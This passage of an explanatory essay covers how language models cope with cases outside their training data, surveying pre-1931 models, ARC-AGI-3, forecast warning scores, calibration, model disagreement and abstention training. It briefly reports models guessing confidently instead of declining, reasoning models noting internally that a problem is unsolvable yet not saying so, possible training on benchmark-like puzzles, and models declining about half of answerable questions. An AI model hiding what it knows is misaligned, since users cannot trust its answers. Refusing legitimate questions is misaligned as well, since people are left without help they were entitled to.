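The largest of these in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could write Python, a language created decades later, after seeing a few Python functions in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

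The model solved a few problems, far fewer than a similar model trained on the web. All its correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher, the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, however, the model could also have made this one-character change by luck.

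Scanning errors also make old text worse training material. In the same team's experiments, models trained on machine-scanned pages learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of talkie's weakness therefore comes from scanning errors rather than from ideas missing from its training data.

Such models give descriptions of later events a lower probability. For talkie, the probability fell after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall for models with other cutoff years, while the probability stayed fairly flat for a modern model. This shows that the cutoffs mostly work and suggests that the older text wasn't enough to predict what happened next, although unfamiliar words and names could account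 for part of the fall.

A model trained on old text can still answer questions about things it has never read about. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on text from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They value such answers as evidence of how Victorians thought, but the description is wrong because the model combined familiar ideas that had nothing to do with computers.

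Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at such a test, called *Machina Mirabilis*. The main difficulty is keeping later text out of the training data, because a model trained on even a few pages about relativity could appear to discover the theory when it was only recalling it. Despite filtering, information about the Second World War and the United Nations leaked into talkie. GPT-1900 was built on text from before 1900, but its standard version includes some later data, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a stricter version from the same developer.

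### Three explanations of success

A strong model might solve a new task by combining skills it already has, by recognising a type of puzzle it practised in training, or by learning the rules as it goes. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Success is likely when | Failure is likely when |
|---|---|---|
| **Combining known skills** | All the necessary skills occur in training, even if the task doesn't | A necessary skill or idea is missing |
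| **Practice on similar puzzles** | The test resembles the practice material | The test is of a different kind |
| **Learning during the task** | The model can try things, see exact results and remember them | Feedback is vague, or the model loses what it learned |

Training on similar puzzles probably helped models with the two earlier ARC tests, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and didn't name the test. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the ARC colour code. ARC Prize suspects that companies' models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. Such training would give them the dense coverage that helped smaller networks with unseen combinations. The colour names show that the model had learned from ARC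 material, but not how much this raised its score.

The differences between public and private games make this explanation less likely for ARC-AGI-3, but they don't rule it out. ARC Prize's report doesn't establish how many similar games Astra practised on, so Astra's low number of actions could come from fast learning or from long practice. A set of games in a new format, built after the model's training ended, would help distinguish the two.

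The best evidence that Astra learned during the task is the difference between its scores in the two harnesses. With the same weights and reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% in one and 96.7% in the other. If Astra had already learned the rules in training, its score would have depended less on what it kept from earlier turns. Part of the gain may come from retaining a plan, which also helps when the rules are familiar.

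Astra's behaviour also fits this explanation. In another setup, where it could run its own code, Astra played a maze game by first writing a program to find paths. It then added rules for fighting guards and a model of how patrols move, and used another program to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system called OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another keeps rewriting and testing a working copy of the game. Its developers report a score of 78.4%, but this was on the easier public games, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

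A model can learn from feedback while also combining skills it already has. A player has to discover what a key does in a particular game, but can already know about walls, movement and gravity. Success in mathematics can also come from combination. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The model trained on text from before 1931, which had no programming skills to combine, could write only tiny programs, though it was also much weaker in general.

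In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack the more basic ability to come up with new explanations from few observations, as Einstein did with general relativity. Solved Erdős problems don't refute this, since a proof may need only known methods. But a lack of hypotheses doesn't explain why the research papers were rejected, because the agents that produced them started with reasonable hypotheses and then tested them badly.

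The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 best supports the view that Astra learned each game's rules while playing and combined them with familiar ideas about objects and space. Practice on similar games may also have helped, but how much is unknown.

### When nobody can check the answer

The games and the conjectures give a model exact feedback. A game shows the result of every action, and that result is always the same in the same situation. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it. The research agents received only written criticism, and they used it poorly.

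The designers also selected games that people could solve without any other information, so a player can always learn enough to win by playing. Customs may not be learnable by trial and error. For example, a model can't test different sums as wedding gifts in Osaka to see which cause offence, so the ability to learn a new game doesn't help it there unless it can ask somebody.

In a rare road accident, the car may have only one chance to react, so it can't learn by trying different actions either.

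## Can a model tell that a case lies outside its data?

A wrong inference does less harm if it comes with a warning. A driverless car can slow down when it detects an unfamiliar scene, and a forecaster can check a doubtful forecast against a physics-based model. The wrong forecasts from the models trained on data without strong cyclones looked like ordinary ones, so forecasters had no reason to check them.

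### Building a warning into a forecast

Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) tried to make such failures visible in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*. They worked with flow matching, which turns random noise into a forecast step by step. The network learns to take nearly straight paths from the noise to the forecast. Because networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, even a physically impossible weather map produces a smooth path and a plausible forecast.

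They therefore gave the network a second goal. During training, a program makes small changes to valid maps to create invalid ones just outside the data, and the network learns to move at the wrong speed and in the wrong direction for these. The warning score measures how far the path strays from a straight line between its start and its end:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\hat{x}_{t_i} - \left[(1-t_i)\,x_0 + t_i\,\hat{x}_1\right]\right|$$

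Here *x*₀ is the noise, *x̂*₁ is the finished forecast, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The vertical bars stand for the average difference per pixel.

The model forecast temperature maps from the ERA5 archive six hours ahead. For the test, the researchers added artificial hot spots to cold regions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered map gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen valid one, and is 0.5 for a useless signal.

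| Warning signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability calculated by an ordinary model | 0.512 |
| Bending of the path in an ordinary model | 0.599 |
| Disagreement among three ordinary models | 0.863 |
| Bending of the path after the new training | 0.991 |

With the threshold set to reject 5% of valid maps, the method accepted only 1.6% of the altered maps, and the forecasts were almost as accurate as before. But it might miss real heat records, because they fit the surrounding weather, while artificial hot spots clash with it. In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits was better at rejecting pictures of clothes (0.955) than Japanese characters (0.860), which look more like digits.

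### Calibrated confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. If the model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can come close to this on average and still be badly overconfident on rare cases:

| | Cases | Confidence | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common** | 95 | 90% | 85 | 89% |
| **Rare** | 5 | 90% | 1 | 20% |
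| **All** | 100 | 90% | 86 | 86% |

Overall, confidence exceeds accuracy by only 4 points, but for the rare cases the gap is 70 points. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*. All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the error is 4 points. Putting the rare cases in a bin of their own doesn't help, because they make up only a twentieth of the total and the weighted average is still 4. A tester has to report the rare group separately. Lowering every confidence to 86% would bring the error to zero, but the model would still give no sign of which answers to doubt.

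This problem occurs in practice with little-documented languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option, such as each department that could handle a request. The models answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

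The team then chose a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right. In Tamil, only 90% of the answers above the same threshold were right, which is double the error rate. The real gap may be larger, because a language model had translated some of the questions, and the models did better on such translations than on human ones.

Two other studies found weaker signals in such languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports larger calibration errors for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that every method they tested was poor at separating true claims from false ones in lower-resource languages. A good calibration score is of little use there because, like a constant confidence of 86%, it doesn't help separate true claims from false ones.

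### Disagreement

Models that agree on familiar cases may differ on unfamiliar ones. In the first table with an empty cell, for example, a model that adds predicts 9 and a model that multiplies predicts 11.7. Their disagreement is a sign that the data don't determine the answer. If both models add, they both predict 9, whether or not that is correct.

A method that takes less computation is to ask one language model the same question many times and compare its answers, which can differ because its choice of words is partly random. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course. Each run had 50 answers per question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement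 runs.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a small check found the same weakness in newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where it agreed with itself at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check covered 48 questions, with ten answers each, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

Repeating a question is least useful for spotting wrong answers when the model is already confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Repeating the question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.516 for one model and 0.535 for the other, barely better than chance. A measure of how widely the last layer spread its probability over possible next words did better, with AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.686.

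A second model can provide a more independent check than the first model's own confidence, which may be high even when the answer is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how improbable one model's answer is according to another.

### Distance from the training examples

A program can also compare the internal vector of a new input with the vectors of the training examples. Almost every new input lies outside their convex hull, so researchers measure how far away it is instead. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

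$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Here *z* is the new vector, μ is the average training vector, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the training vectors spread around that average. A difference from the average increases *d*² more where the training vectors vary less. For example, if a vector has two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the training data, being 10 above average on the first adds 1 to *d*², while being 10 above average on the second adds 100.

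A program can check whether an input lies outside a classifier's training data by measuring the input's distance to the centre of the nearest category. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each input with individual training examples can take a lot of computing resources for large datasets. *TrustMix* (2026) found that including vectors from a network's middle layers gave a better warning than using only the last layer. For ImageNet, 1% of the training data was enough to estimate the average and the spread.

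Texts are harder to compare because a language model produces a vector for every token. The usual solution is to average the vectors, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that this can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, the numbers 1 and −1 have the same average as 0 and 0.

Distance from the training data measures how unusual an input is, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. The question about walking to the car wash closely resembles ordinary questions about short distances. A large tea may also lie close to the drinks in the café's records, whether or not the café charges extra for the pot.

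### Training a model to decline

Language models often answer when they should decline. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1 on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training for reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state this in their answer.

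Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they still often guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 specialist questions and instructs them to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and it answered 81% of the rest incorrectly rather than declining.

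By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. It therefore answered 37% of the questions wrongly, or about 86% of those it didn't get right. In September, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43, which means it gave wrong answers to about 73% of the questions it didn't get right. Much of the improvement in scores therefore came from answering more questions correctly.

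Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns *c* and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right then earns more by declining whenever *p* is below *c*. But if *c* is 0.4 and an untrained model solves only 20% of the problems, it can double its average reward by always declining. It then makes almost no attempts, so training has no successes to reinforce. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw this happen with a standard training method. They replaced the average reward with

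$$J = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where *p_S* is the probability of success and *p_E* the probability of error. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, so the model always has a reason to keep trying.

A model with 4 billion weights learned to follow instructions that set five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut its errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model was weak at these problems and must have declined at least 73% of them, but most of those it declined were problems it would otherwise have answered incorrectly.

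Some of this ability carried over to other subjects. Although this training covered only mathematics, more cautious instructions also made the model better at declining to answer on *AbstentionBench*, which includes history and medicine. Its score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals, rose from 0.472 to 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a similar model without this training.

*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions. Its training reduced the rate of false answers by 38.6% for a Llama 3.1 model and 20.3% for a Qwen 2.5 model, while accuracy rose slightly.

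### Shared gaps

All these warnings depend on what the models learned, so a gap in the training data can affect the warning as well as the answer. Asking several models may not help if they learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

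*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about ten features of each of 300 writing systems. On 172 of the 3,000 items, all four gave the same wrong answer, so checking for disagreement between the models would not have caught these errors. Some of these cases may be coincidences, because models can easily agree by chance on yes-or-no questions.

Still, a model can detect that an input is unfamiliar without being able to answer correctly, as with the altered temperature maps. Confidence also fell in every language that Du and colleagues compared with English, though not by enough. In Tamil, confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 85.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 in English.

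Comparing answers from different models can also reveal errors that comparing one model's repeated answers misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's answers varied least. Other models disagreed with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. Disagreement between models is therefore a weaker sign of error when they share gaps in their training data, but it is still informative.

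The evidence that a model can tell when a case lies outside its data is strongest for inputs that look unusual. It is much weaker for familiar-looking cases with a hidden interaction, such as two drugs that are dangerous only when taken together. Even when several models are compared, they may all confidently give the same wrong answer if none has learned about the interaction.

### After the warning

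When a system is warned that a case may lie outside its training data, it can ask the user, look up the missing fact or hand the case to someone else. Asking works only if the user has the fact, and looking it up works only if somebody has written it down. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even a model with little knowledge can be useful if it detects which questions it can't answer, because it can send those to a search tool.

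Handing a case over helps only if the recipient is better at it. In Ding's data, sending questions that smaller models were uncertain about to GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the middle-sized model for every question gave 40%.

Models also have to act on their uncertainty. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models on prices, match results and rainfall that nobody could reliably predict. The share of cases in which a model committed to a prediction ranged from 0 to 100% across models. Adding one instruction made models act more in line with their uncertainty.

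Too many warnings make a system less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. The paper recommends that when a model declines, it should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

When real problems are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 weather maps is invalid, and a detector catches 98.4% of the invalid maps but also rejects 5% of the valid ones, as in the temperature test. Out of 100,000 maps, it would flag about 98 invalid maps and 4,995 valid ones, so only one warning in 52 would be correct. People who must check every warning may stop paying attention, or a queue may build up, as it did for Waymo's cars during the power cut.

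The right threshold for checking an answer depends on the costs of checks and errors. A $2 check that reliably prevents a $100 error is worth making when the chance of that error is above 2%. Less familiar cases need more checks for the same accuracy. To get 95% of accepted answers right, the models that Du and colleagues tested had to decline to answer 15% of the questions in English and 40% in Tamil.
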